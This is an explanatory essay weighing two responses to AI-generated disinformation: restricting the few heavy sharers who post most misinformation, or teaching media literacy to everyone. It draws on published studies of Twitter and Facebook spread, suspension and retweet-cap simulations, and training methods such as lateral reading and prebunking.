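# Acting on heavy sharers or teaching media literacy to everyone against AI-generated disinformation

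## How disinformation reaches people and where each strategy acts

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation is the wider term and covers all false or misleading content, including what people share in good faith. The distinction goes back to at least 1995, when the scholar Peter Hernon distinguished deliberate attempts to mislead from honest mistakes (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022, *How can we combat online misinformation?*). The same text can be disinformation when its author posts it knowing it is false, but only misinformation when someone who believes it forwards it.

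Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made disinformation easier to produce. One proposed response is to act on heavy sharers, the few accounts that post most of the misinformation on a platform (researchers also call them supersharers or superspreaders). A platform can show their posts to fewer people or remove the accounts permanently (deplatforming). Another proposed response is media literacy training, meaning any teaching that helps people judge the reliability of what they see, from a short list of tips to a school course.

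### From the writer to the reader

In late 2023 a false story spread that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that helped spread such stories. The site belonged to a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Most of its articles were ordinary news from other outlets, which helped the planted stories look credible.

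Until September 2023 the operators copied these articles almost word for word. Then they began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite them with the slant they wanted, and apparently used AI scores to help choose the articles. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier months before AI. The range of topics widened, and in a survey experiment the articles were as persuasive as the older ones. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed inside the operation at the same time. By comparison, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that in 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency needed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week.

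Once a claim exists, someone has to share it, by posting it or passing it on, before others can see it. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, mapped the spread of about one billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Only 1.2 percent of the posts got 100 reshares or more, but these drew 54.5 percent of all views. Most content spread by broadcast from Pages, the public profiles of celebrities, politicians and news outlets, which can have any number of followers. Misinformation spread more slowly, through long chains of reshares by ordinary users. González-Bailón and colleagues think the most likely reason is Facebook's own rules, since at the time the company penalized Pages and Groups for repeated false posts but mostly left individual users alone.

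Friends and followers do not see everything that an account shares. Ranking software picks a small part of the available posts for each person's feed. The social network X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it worked. For each visit the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts that the user did not follow. It then predicted how likely the user was to react to each post in various ways, and added the predictions up with fixed weights:

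score = 13.5 × chance of a reply + 1.0 × chance of a repost + 0.5 × chance of a like + further terms

Likes and reposts can therefore make up for missing replies. A post that the software expects to draw replies from 1 percent of viewers, reposts from 5 percent and likes from 20 percent scores 0.285. A post with expected rates of 2, 0.5 and 3 percent scores 0.290, although twice as many people would be expected to reply. X has since lowered the reply weight to 5.0 but still adds up the weighted rates. This matters for misinformation because, among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of the reactions to tweets that linked to doubtful sites and 46.4 percent for tweets that linked to reputable ones. In Li and Gao's simulation of the algorithm, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between doubtful and reputable content, but holding a post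 back until the software expected enough replies did narrow it.

At the end of this chain, a person sees the claim. One person seeing one item is an exposure, and the reach of a message is the number of different people exposed to it. A person who sees a claim may not believe it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older model from political science in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Persuasion, a change of opinion caused by a message, requires both receiving and accepting the message.

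A few of the people who see the claim pass it on to their friends, which can greatly extend its reach. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's own records of who saw what. Only 5.67 percent of the Facebook users who saw posts from deceptive networks reshared them. Yet one network of fake profiles, run by the marketing firm Rally Forge, reached 1.3 million people directly and 13 million through reshares by accounts outside the network.

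### What generative AI changes on the way

Besides the effect on cost seen at DC Weekly, AI also multiplies the versions of a message. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took messages that two American disinformation campaigns had posted repeatedly in identical words and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. The vocabulary became 44 percent more varied while the meaning stayed nearly the same. In an experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the paraphrases gave higher estimates than a control group of how many people agreed with the false story. Identical copies had no significant effect on these estimates, though the difference between copies and paraphrases was too small to be sure of. Paraphrasing may help propagandists more by avoiding detection, since a platform can search for duplicate text, but the AI-text detectors that Dash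 and colleagues tried failed to recognize the paraphrases.

Language models can also write fluent text tailored to the reader at little cost. Earlier bots were repetitive and poor at conversation, and human operators were slow and expensive, according to *IO Factory* (2026). A language model can also hold a live conversation and answer a voter's objections. In two experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Chen and colleagues found a chatbot about as persuasive as a campaign video. They estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to take part, against $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they judged ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up, because a chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it. The models they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the results are better evidence of the problem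 of finding an audience than of how persuasive a chatbot can be now.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) ranks operations by how far they combine these abilities, from people who use AI to write or translate posts to swarms, which are groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate and adapt. The parts of such swarms already exist, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous ones are in wide use.

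### Why fewer shares need not mean far fewer exposures

Counting shares gives a post that ten people see the same weight as one that ten thousand see. Suppose that a false claim appears in 100 Facebook posts in one week, and that a tenth of an account's friends or followers see each post. Two heavy sharers post it 40 times each, and ten ordinary users and ten Pages post it once each. Every user, heavy sharer or not, has 500 friends, and each Page has 18,000 followers, close to the averages that González-Bailón and colleagues give for Facebook in 2020. For simplicity, nobody is connected to more than one of these accounts.

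| Who posts the claim | Posts | Exposures | People reached, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heavy sharers | 80 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten ordinary users | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| Ten Pages | 10 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 100 | 22,500 | 19,500 |

If Facebook removes the two heavy sharers, shares fall by 80 percent, exposures by 18 percent and reach by about 5 percent. Heavy sharers post repeatedly to the same friends, so their many shares add few new readers.

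This result depends on how large the Pages are assumed to be and where they got the claim. A few very large Pages raise the average follower count, but the median Page had only 859 followers. With ten Pages of that size, the same removal would cut exposures by about 75 percent. If the Pages had picked up the claim from a heavy sharer, an early removal might have prevented nearly all the exposures, including those the sharer did not cause directly. The Rally Forge figures show that such indirect spread can be ten times as large as direct spread.

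### What researchers have mostly measured

Most measurements of who spreads misinformation come from Twitter before 2023, where outside researchers could see who posted and who reshared, but not who saw a post. This matters for both strategies. Some researchers estimate exposure from audience size. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025), for instance, adds up the followers of each account that posted, as if every follower saw every tweet. This is a rough guide, because the ranking described above hides many posts from followers and shows others to strangers. Shares are no better a guide to exposure. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites a US study of Facebook in which fake news sites drew 7.0 percent of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 percent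 of clicks in representative data.

The other weakness is how studies measure misinformation. Most count links to low-credibility sources, sites that raters judge not to follow basic journalistic standards, instead of checking individual claims. Li and Gao do so partly because a site's rating is available as soon as someone posts a link, before anyone has checked the claim. But unreliable sites also publish true stories, and false claims often spread without a link. In 2020, about 114,000 widely reshared Facebook posts were marked false based on fact-checkers' ratings, and users rather than Pages or Groups had started 89 percent of them. Only about 16,000 came from a Page, Group or web domain with a record of repeated false posts, so a study that looked only at known bad sources would have missed about six in seven.

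Newer studies of other platforms often also measure disinformation by counting links to low-credibility sites. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) reports that ten accounts posted 62 percent of such links on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. This count leaves out AI-written posts that contain no link.

### Where the two strategies act

Johansson and colleagues sort responses to misinformation by when they happen. Media literacy courses belong to the stage that prepares people before they see false content, and deplatforming belongs to the stage that limits its spread. The training takes effect later, when a trained person sees a claim and decides whether to believe it and whether to share it.

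Removing a heavy sharer eliminates that account's posts and all the reshares that would have followed from them. It doesn't help someone who meets the same claim through another account, or in a private conversation with a chatbot, where there may be no share to prevent. Media literacy training doesn't change the first wave of exposures, but it can reduce the chance that a reader accepts the claim and, through fewer reshares, the size of later waves. Training methods range from tips to verification exercises, and several of them appear among the nine types of intervention that *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2024) distinguishes.

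*Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) calculates the effect on later waves with simple arithmetic. If a user sees r false posts for every true one, and shares a fraction f of the false posts and a fraction t of the true ones, the user's friends receive fr/t false posts for every true one. Someone who sees equal numbers of both, and shares 10 percent of the false posts and 20 percent of the true ones, passes on one false post for every two true ones. If making people warier of everything lowers both rates by five percentage points, to 5 and 15 percent, the mix improves to one false post for every three true ones, but the friends also receive a quarter fewer true posts.

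### An older form of the same choice

Public health has faced this choice for decades. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Geoffrey Rose (1985) distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the people most likely to fall ill, from a population strategy, which tries to lower everyone's risk a little. Screening for very high blood pressure and prescribing tablets is a high-risk strategy, while a campaign to get a whole country to eat less salt is a population strategy.

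The high-risk strategy can disappoint because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Rose illustrated this with births of children with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over faced by far the highest risk but accounted for only 13 percent of cases, because they had so few of the births. Mothers under 30 faced the lowest risk but had 78 percent of births and about half the cases. Rose also considered the high-risk strategy palliative, because each generation brings new people at risk, much as new accounts can replace those that a platform removes. The population strategy has a weakness that he called the prevention paradox: a measure may do a great deal for a population but very little for any one participant, so people have little reason to take part. Media literacy training has the same problem with people who rarely see false news.

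High blood pressure endangers the person who has it, but a heavy sharer's posts go to other people, so acting on one account can protect many readers. Misinformation reshares are also more concentrated than Down's syndrome cases were. Rose's high-risk mothers had about an eighth of the cases, while about 1 percent of Facebook users made most of the misinformation reshares in 2020. Judged by reshares, the high-risk strategy therefore looks far stronger for misinformation than it did for Down's syndrome. Its advantage in reducing exposures depends on who else spreads the claim, as it did with the Pages in the invented example.

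## The case for acting on heavy sharers

Supporters of acting on heavy sharers mainly argue that if a fraction of one percent of accounts post most of the links to unreliable sites, a platform can restrict those accounts and leave nearly everyone else alone. It can identify them from their past posts without judging their motives. It also doesn't have to change readers' minds or teach them to resist claims that never appear in their feeds.

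Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, also argue from democratic theory that public debate depends on citizens having an equal voice, and that people who post enormous volumes distort that debate. They compare this to authoritarian governments flooding the internet with posts to divert public opinion. The argument would apply to some extent even if the posts were true.

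### How few people post most of it

The main evidence is the same three researchers' study of the 2020 US presidential election. They matched voter records to Twitter accounts by name and place, keeping only names that were unique in their city or state. This gave them a panel of 664,391 registered voters who were active on Twitter around the election. They counted the panel's political tweets that linked to fake news sites, meaning low-credibility sources that pose as news outlets. On an average day, 7.0 percent of the panel's political links led to such sites. A group of 2,107 people, 0.3 percent of the panel, posted 80 percent of the links to fake news sites.

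On almost any subject, a few people post far more than the rest, but fake news sharing was unusually concentrated. For other political news, 11,199 people, 1.7 percent of the panel, produced 80 percent of the links. *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) also uses software to sort the panel's tweets into topics and calculates a Gini coefficient for each, which is 0 when everyone shares a topic equally often and approaches 1 when a single person does all the sharing. Fake news was more concentrated than 99 percent of the topics.

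An earlier study found even stronger concentration. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, followed 16,442 accounts matched to voters, and 0.1 percent of them posted 79.8 percent of the fake news links. But 0.1 percent of that panel is about 16 people, so a handful of unusual accounts could have produced the result. The pattern held in the 2020 panel, which was 40 times as large, though the group of heavy sharers was somewhat bigger.

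Grinberg and colleagues also estimated who received fake news, using a sample of tweets from the accounts each panel member followed. One percent of the panel received 80 percent of the fake news. Assuming people saw 5 percent of the posts from accounts they followed, the average panel member outside the extreme groups saw about ten fake news links in the last month of the campaign. Supporters of acting on heavy sharers can use this to argue against training everyone, since most of the people trained would rarely see fake news.

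The evidence from Facebook is thinner. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, obtained the Facebook posting records of 1,191 Americans who took a 2016 election survey and agreed to provide them. Only 8.5 percent had shared any article from a fake news site, and most of those had shared just one. Thirteen people, 1.1 percent of the sample, had shared five or more. The published distribution implies that these 13 made between half and 70 percent of all the shares. That is less concentrated than on Twitter, but a sample of this size would include only one or two people from the most active 0.1 percent. Half of the respondents with Facebook accounts also declined to provide their data.

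Some researchers count how often people reshare an account's posts instead of how many links it posts. Yang, Pierri and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, found that a minority of accounts dominated the spread of low-credibility links about the pandemic on both Twitter and Facebook. Many of these accounts were verified, meaning that the platform had confirmed their identity, and they often belonged to the low-credibility sites themselves. The Facebook data covered public Pages and groups, not ordinary users. In *One year of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on Twitter*, Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues (2022) found that about 800 verified accounts drew roughly 35 percent of the reshares of vaccine misinformation on an average day in 2021. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s account drew more than 13 percent of the retweets.

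All these figures date from 2016 to 2021, so they leave open who posts AI-made content now.

### Who heavy sharers are and whom they reach

Among the 641,144 panel members whose follow lists the researchers could obtain, 5.2 percent followed at least one of these heavy sharers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.4 percent of Americans on Twitter followed an account run by Russia's influence campaign in 2016. They also estimate that the 2020 presidential candidates would have had to spend about $20 million on digital advertising to match the heavy sharers' reach.

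As in the 2016 study, the researchers used a sample of tweets from the accounts each person followed. For the average follower of a heavy sharer, 4.11 percent of the political news available in these tweets came from fake news sites, compared with 1.66 percent for the average panel member. On average, 24.4 percent of the fake news that these followers could see came from heavy sharers, and 11.3 percent of the followers had no other source of it.

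These numbers support the case less strongly than the 80 percent figure does. If Twitter had removed every heavy sharer in the panel, three quarters of the fake news available to their average follower would have remained, and nearly nine in ten followers would still have had some source of it. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues conclude that heavy sharers were influential members of communities where fake news was already common, and did not draw unwitting people toward it.

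The 24.4 percent is probably too low, however, because the panel covers only about 3 percent of adult US Twitter users. Someone who follows a heavy sharer in the panel may follow several more outside it, and the estimate treats those others as ordinary sources. The 5.2 percent is too low for the same reason. But there are also more accounts to act on than the 2,107 in the panel. If other American adults on Twitter shared as the panel did, the platform had about 70,000 heavy sharers in the US in 2020. That is still a tiny part of the platform, but acting on them would mean far more decisions and appeals.

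Heavy sharers were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the average panel member, and 59 percent were women. A disproportionate number lived in Florida, Arizona and Texas. Republicans made up 64 percent of heavy sharers according to the article, and registered Republicans made up 38 percent according to the supplement. The higher figure probably leaves out people whose voter record shows no party, as in Texas, which does not register voters by party. Republicans were over-represented by either figure, since the supplement gives 14 percent for the whole panel. AAAS's *Studied on social media*, a press release from the publisher of *Science*, described heavy sharers as mainly middle-aged Republican women in conservative states. The data show only that each of these groups was separately over-represented.

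Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many of the heavy sharers of 2016 were partly automated. To test this for 2020, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues took accounts that a bot-detection program rated as likely bots and read their tweets by hand. They concluded that at most 7.1 percent of heavy sharers were bots. Heavy sharers also posted at about the same hours as other users and were no more likely to use apps that can post automatically. But retweets, which repost other people's tweets, made up 74.7 percent of the average heavy sharer's tweets, against 32.7 percent for the average panel member. Although the researchers could not exclude subtler forms of automation, they think the simplest explanation is that these people retweeted by hand.

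Heavy sharers are harder to remove than bots. Platform rules against fake or automated accounts do not cover them, which may be why so many of them survived Twitter's purges. They are also real citizens with political opinions, so restricting them raises free speech objections that don't arise when a platform deletes a network of fake profiles.

### Finding heavy sharers in advance

A platform can act in time only if it can tell who will spread misinformation in the coming months. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, tested whether past behavior predicts this. They took a 10 percent sample of public tweets from January to October 2020 and selected those that linked to any of 738 low-credibility sites. They ranked 47,012 accounts by their record in January and February, then calculated how many of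 the retweets of low-credibility content over the next eight months went to posts by the top-ranked accounts.

They compared four ways of ranking accounts: by number of followers, by likelihood of being a bot, by total retweets of the account's low-credibility posts, and by h-index. The h-index was invented to measure scholars by their citations. Here, an account's h-index is the largest number h such that it has written at least h posts with low-credibility links that other users reshared at least h times each. Three invented accounts show how this works.

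| Account | Reshares of each post it wrote with a low-credibility link | Total reshares | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 4, 3, 0 | 23 | 3 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | none (it only retweets other people's links) | 0 | 0 |

Account A has three posts with at least three reshares each, but not four posts with at least four, so its h-index is 3. Account B has more than four times as many reshares in total, but they all came from one post, so its h-index is 1. The h-index therefore favors accounts that repeatedly attract reshares over accounts with a single widely reshared post.

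Ranking accounts by followers or bot score worked badly. Removing the ten accounts with the most followers would have removed almost none of the low-credibility content. The two rankings based on past reshares did nearly as well as a perfect ranking made with hindsight. The top ten accounts by h-index drew 34.6 percent of all retweets of low-credibility content in the following eight months, compared with 38.1 percent for the best possible ten. The top 1,000, a quarter of one percent of the accounts that posted such content, drew between 73 and 78 percent.

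DeVerna and colleagues prefer the h-index to total reshares because banning the accounts it picks out would remove less other material. Low-credibility sites made up 7 percent of the links posted by the median account chosen by h-index, compared with 3 percent for total reshares, so even among the worst offenders the typical account mostly linked to other sites.

This method has two gaps. About 13 percent of the later retweets went to posts by accounts that had written no low-credibility posts in January and February, so no ranking based on those months could have caught those accounts. The h-index also misses people like account C, because Twitter credits every retweet to the author of the original tweet. The heavy sharers in the 2020 voter panel mostly retweeted, so many of them would have a low h-index. A platform would need to count reshares to find the people who supply misinformation,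 and also count posts to find those who pass it on.

Twitter seems to have had more trouble acting on prominent accounts than finding them. Of the 250 accounts that ranked highest by h-index or total reshares, 48 were verified, but only 3 percent of those that Twitter suspended were. Accounts with more than 150,000 followers were also less likely to have been suspended, even though the accounts with the most followers tended to spread the most low-credibility content. DeVerna and colleagues suggest this is because platforms fear bad publicity and political pressure.

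### What suspensions and daily limits would remove

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used their panel to simulate two policies. In the first, Twitter suspends heavy sharers as soon as it has a month of data. The researchers ranked the panel by fake news links posted in August 2020 and selected the top 1,639 accounts, which together posted 80 percent of the links. Suspending them at the end of the month would have removed 66.8 percent of the panel's fake news shares from September to November. The figure is below 80 percent because other people became heavy sharers after August. Repeating the selection every month would have caught some of them.

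The August list was fairly accurate. Of the 1,639 people on it, 1,421 were also among the 2,107 heavy sharers over the full four months. The other 218 would have lost their accounts even though they were not heavy sharers over that period.

Suspension also removes a lot of other speech. The average heavy sharer posted 15.9 political links a day, of which 2.8 led to fake news sites. Suspending that person would have removed nearly five other political links for every fake news link, along with everything else they posted.

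The second, milder policy lets everyone keep their account but caps how many times a day each person can retweet. The researchers tried three limits and compared heavy sharers of fake news with the 11,199 heaviest sharers of other political news.

| Retweets allowed per day | Heavy sharers affected | Their fake news tweets removed | Their other tweets removed | Heaviest sharers of other political news affected |
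|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7% | 42.4% | 45.6% | 47.7% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 20.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 12.5% | 14.7% | 7.7% |

At each limit, heavy sharers would have lost a slightly larger proportion of their other tweets than of their fake news, because the limit counts retweets regardless of their content. But it hardly affects ordinary users. Less than 1 percent of a random sample of the panel would ever have reached a limit of 50, while the average heavy sharer would have reached it on 36 of 122 days. A limit of 200 singles out heavy sharers of fake news much better, but it removes only an eighth of their fake news.

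Since heavy sharers posted 80 percent of the panel's fake news, a limit of 50 would have cut the panel's total by about a third, half as much as the suspensions. In Grinberg and colleagues' simulation for 2016, a narrower limit of 20 political links a day reduced fake news content by 32 percent and affected only 1 percent of the content posted by people who were not heavy sharers. Limiting only political links, or only retweets with links, would probably spare more harmless posts than limiting all retweets. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues also mention a gentler version, in which the platform tells people they have shared a lot in a short time and invites them to continue later.

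Limits on how much people can share may suit Twitter better than Facebook. Most heavy sharers of fake news on Twitter were also among the heaviest sharers of other political news, so a limit would catch them. In the Facebook sample, Guess and colleagues found that the people who posted most were, if anything, less likely to share fake news, so a general limit there would mostly restrict people who don't share it.

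Both simulations assume that nobody changes their behavior in response to the policies. But a suspended person may open a new account, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone with a daily limit may save it for the posts they care about most, which could well be the fake ones. The simulations also leave out any further retweets the removed posts would have attracted, so they may understate how well the policies work. And they measure shares, which fell much more than exposures in the invented Facebook example.

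### Whether the link counts measure misinformation

Critics can object that these link counts include true stories. To test this, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues drew 50 random tweets with links to fake news sites, read the articles, and searched for fact-checks of the main claim. A fact-checking organization had found the claim false in 17 cases (34 percent). Because the sample was small, the true figure could be from about 22 to 48 percent. So up to two thirds of the "fake news" in the main result may not have been false.

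Supporters can reasonably reply that 34 percent is a minimum, because fact-checkers examine only some claims and an article they never checked may still be false. Of 50 tweets that linked to other news sites, only one led to a known falsehood, so the list of sites does separate worse sources from better ones. Pierri and colleagues did a similar check of 50 low-credibility links about COVID-19 vaccines, but researched each article themselves instead of relying on existing fact-checks. They classed 38 as misinformation and only seven as factual, and six of those seven came from state propaganda outlets such as Russia's RT.

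The difference between 34 and 76 percent is partly due to method. Pierri and colleagues used a stricter list of sites, looked at one topic where false claims were common, and classed an article as factual only if other sources confirmed all its claims. The proportion of false stories in the 2020 election data is therefore uncertain, though probably well above a third. In the suspension test, a 66.8 percent cut in fake news links would mean an equal cut in false stories only if false stories made up the same proportion of those links for heavy and occasional sharers, which the researchers did not test.

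The choice of sites might also be politically biased, which would affect who counts as a heavy sharer. The list used for 2020 draws on ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites on nine criteria, such as correcting errors and naming owners. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues set a stricter bar for listing a site and left out some conservative outlets that NewsGuard rated as low-credibility, including Breitbart and the Washington Times. When they used NewsGuard's ratings instead, heavy sharers had nearly the same age, sex and party profile. They still consider it an open question whether raters cover sites of all political leanings equally well.

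### True stories that mislead

A harder problem for the case is that people can mislead by sharing accurate articles from respectable newspapers, which no list of unreliable sites will include. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, give the example of a 2022 Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, but it suggested to many readers that the vaccines did not work. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people are vaccinated and that the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 70 percent. For every 20 deaths among the unvaccinated there will be 24 among the vaccinated, even though each vaccinated person is much safer. People who shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable sites were unusually likely to share the Post's article too.

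To see how common this was, Goel and colleagues analysed news links that about 1.6 million US voters posted on Twitter between 2018 and 2021. They identified mainstream articles that people who shared fake news also tended to share. They used software to extract short narratives, such as "vaccine kill people", from fake news articles and from claims that fact-checkers had found false. These mainstream articles contained 0.94 of the narratives on average, compared with 0.58 for other articles from the same outlets. Some overlap is inevitable because news reports share a vocabulary, so the difference matters more than either number. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the political leaning of each article's audience, but it was modest, with odds about 1.24 times as high.

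This finding partly supports the case for acting on accounts. Fact-checks and warning labels work on one story at a time and can't do anything about accurate ones, while a limit on a heavy sharer's retweets applies to accurate and inaccurate stories alike. But a platform would struggle to justify punishing someone for posting a true Washington Post article, and such articles reach most of their readers without help from heavy sharers.

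The most serious challenge comes from Allen, Watts and Rand (2024). *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* estimates how much different kinds of stories discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine in the first three months of 2021. In experiments, they measured how each of the headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results, along with crowd ratings and machine learning, to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook, then multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who had seen it.

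Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw them. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a University of Minnesota news report, flagged stories had 8.7 million views among roughly 233 million US users, or one view for every 27 people. In the experiments, false claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. Spread over all users, that is about 0.05 points per person, matching the researchers' estimate. Their estimate for unflagged stories that raised doubts about the vaccine was 2.28 points, 46 times as much. MIT Sloan's press release *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) adds that one mainstream story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all flagged stories. Links to low-credibility sites of every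 kind accounted for 5.1 percent of views.

If those estimates are right, a platform could remove every low-credibility link about vaccines and leave most of the harm in place. Supporters of acting on heavy sharers can answer that the estimates are extrapolated from 130 headlines and concern what people said they intended, not whether they got vaccinated. They can also say that an average over 233 million users doesn't show the effect on the small minority who see false stories repeatedly and may be harmed most. These are fair points, but the gap is 46-fold, so the estimates could be well off without changing the conclusion.

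Jennifer Allen, the study's lead author, recommends that platforms prioritize reviewing content from the accounts with the most followers. This would also mean acting on few accounts, but many of them would be newspapers and broadcasters that publish accurate stories under misleading headlines. The measures that Baribi-Bartov and colleagues tested would do little about those headlines. Suspending a major newspaper over one headline would be disproportionate, and a limit of 50 retweets a day would not affect an outlet that can reach millions of people with one post.

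## The case for teaching media literacy to everyone

Media literacy training acts on readers instead of sources, so it can also help with true stories that mislead. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, gives a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination as an example of misinformation. The headline was true, but it implied that the vaccine caused the death, for which there was no evidence at the time. Training can teach readers that one event following another does not mean the first caused the second.

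Supporters also argue that people can use the same skills on different platforms. Someone who knows how to check a source can do it on X, in a private WhatsApp group or when a chatbot cites a website, while a platform that removes an account protects only its own users. Fact-checkers need to know what a false claim is before they can respond to it, but trainers don't, which matters when a language model can write new claims faster than anyone can check them. False claims use much the same techniques, such as emotional manipulation and faulty logic, so people can learn to recognize these techniques before a new claim appears.

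Training also spares platforms and governments from deciding which claims people may see. Van der Linden and colleagues concede that changing the platforms could do more to curb the spread of misinformation, but they concentrate on measures for individuals because these raise fewer problems for free expression and depend less on the goodwill of technology companies, which can change. Anstead, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation*, point out that X relaxed its measures against misinformation after Elon Musk bought it, and that Meta announced in January 2025 that it would close its fact-checking service.

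So far few people have had any training in media literacy. Anstead and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in 11 European countries, which found that 9 percent of people aged 16 to 70 had been trained to use online tools against misinformation and 58 percent were interested in such training. France teaches media literacy in compulsory schooling, but a 2020 report on the United States found that laws rarely required schools to teach it.

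### How the main kinds of training work

The shortest kind of training is a list of tips. In April 2017 Facebook put its "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries and also printed them in full-page newspaper advertisements. The US version had ten tips, including one to be skeptical of headlines, because a shocking claim that sounds unbelievable probably is. Readers can follow such a rule without doing any research. It replaces their usual quick impressions, such as whether a headline seems familiar, with a better test. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* contrasts tips with long courses, which aim at lasting critical thinking but are slower and harder to offer to large numbers of people.

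Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, trace the idea to Sam Wineburg, who studied how historians judge old documents. Almost three decades later, Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched professional fact-checkers evaluate websites. The fact-checkers paid almost no attention to the article and immediately left it to search for information about the outlet and the author. This was faster and more accurate than vertical reading, the usual practice of staying on a page and studying it closely.

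DC Weekly, the Russian-run site with AI-rewritten articles, would probably have looked genuine to a vertical reader. A lateral reader who met the story about Zelenskyy's yachts there would do something like this:

1. Before reading closely, note the names of the outlet and the author.
2. Open a new browser tab and search for the outlet's name with a word such as "owner" or "Wikipedia", ignoring results from the site itself.
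3. Look through several results for what researchers or established news organizations have written about the site. Someone searching today could find Wack and colleagues' study of it.
4. Search for the author. An invented journalist will probably have no earlier employer and no articles elsewhere.
5. Search for the claim. Large newspapers would report a president's purchase of luxury yachts, so it counts against the story if none of them does.
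6. Go back to the article only if the outlet and the claim still look sound.

Steps 2 to 4 check the source and step 5 checks the claim. Some courses teach only one of these. The method works less well when a site is only a few days old and nobody has written about it. It is suspicious if nobody else mentions a supposedly established newspaper, but an honest new local newsletter would have no mentions either. Lateral readers also rely on other people's verdicts, so the method does little for someone who distrusts both Wikipedia and the large newspapers.

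Prebunking means showing people a weakened example of misleading content in advance so that they recognize the real thing later. Most of it follows inoculation theory, which compares this process to vaccination. It combines a warning that someone may try to mislead you with an explanation of what is wrong with the attempt. Trainers can prepare people for a particular claim, but they have to guess which one, so those who want general protection usually teach people to recognize manipulation techniques. A short video about emotional manipulation might show an exaggerated post on a harmless subject and point out the words meant to make viewers angry.

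Games require more of people. In *Bad News*, the best-known one, the player acts as a producer of fake news and learns six techniques by using them: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling. The theory is that people resist a trick better if they have figured out for themselves how it works.

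School courses take longer and usually include practice on real webpages. In *Training lower secondary students in epistemic strategies to counter online misinformation*, Marten, Aßmann and colleagues (2025) taught some of 210 seventh- and eighth-graders to check who is behind a source and to compare its claims with other sources. The rest took a different course about misinformation. The pupils who learned the two strategies were better at recognizing credible sources and debunking social media posts. Because both groups learned about misinformation, the difference probably came from the strategies, not just from greater awareness of the problem.

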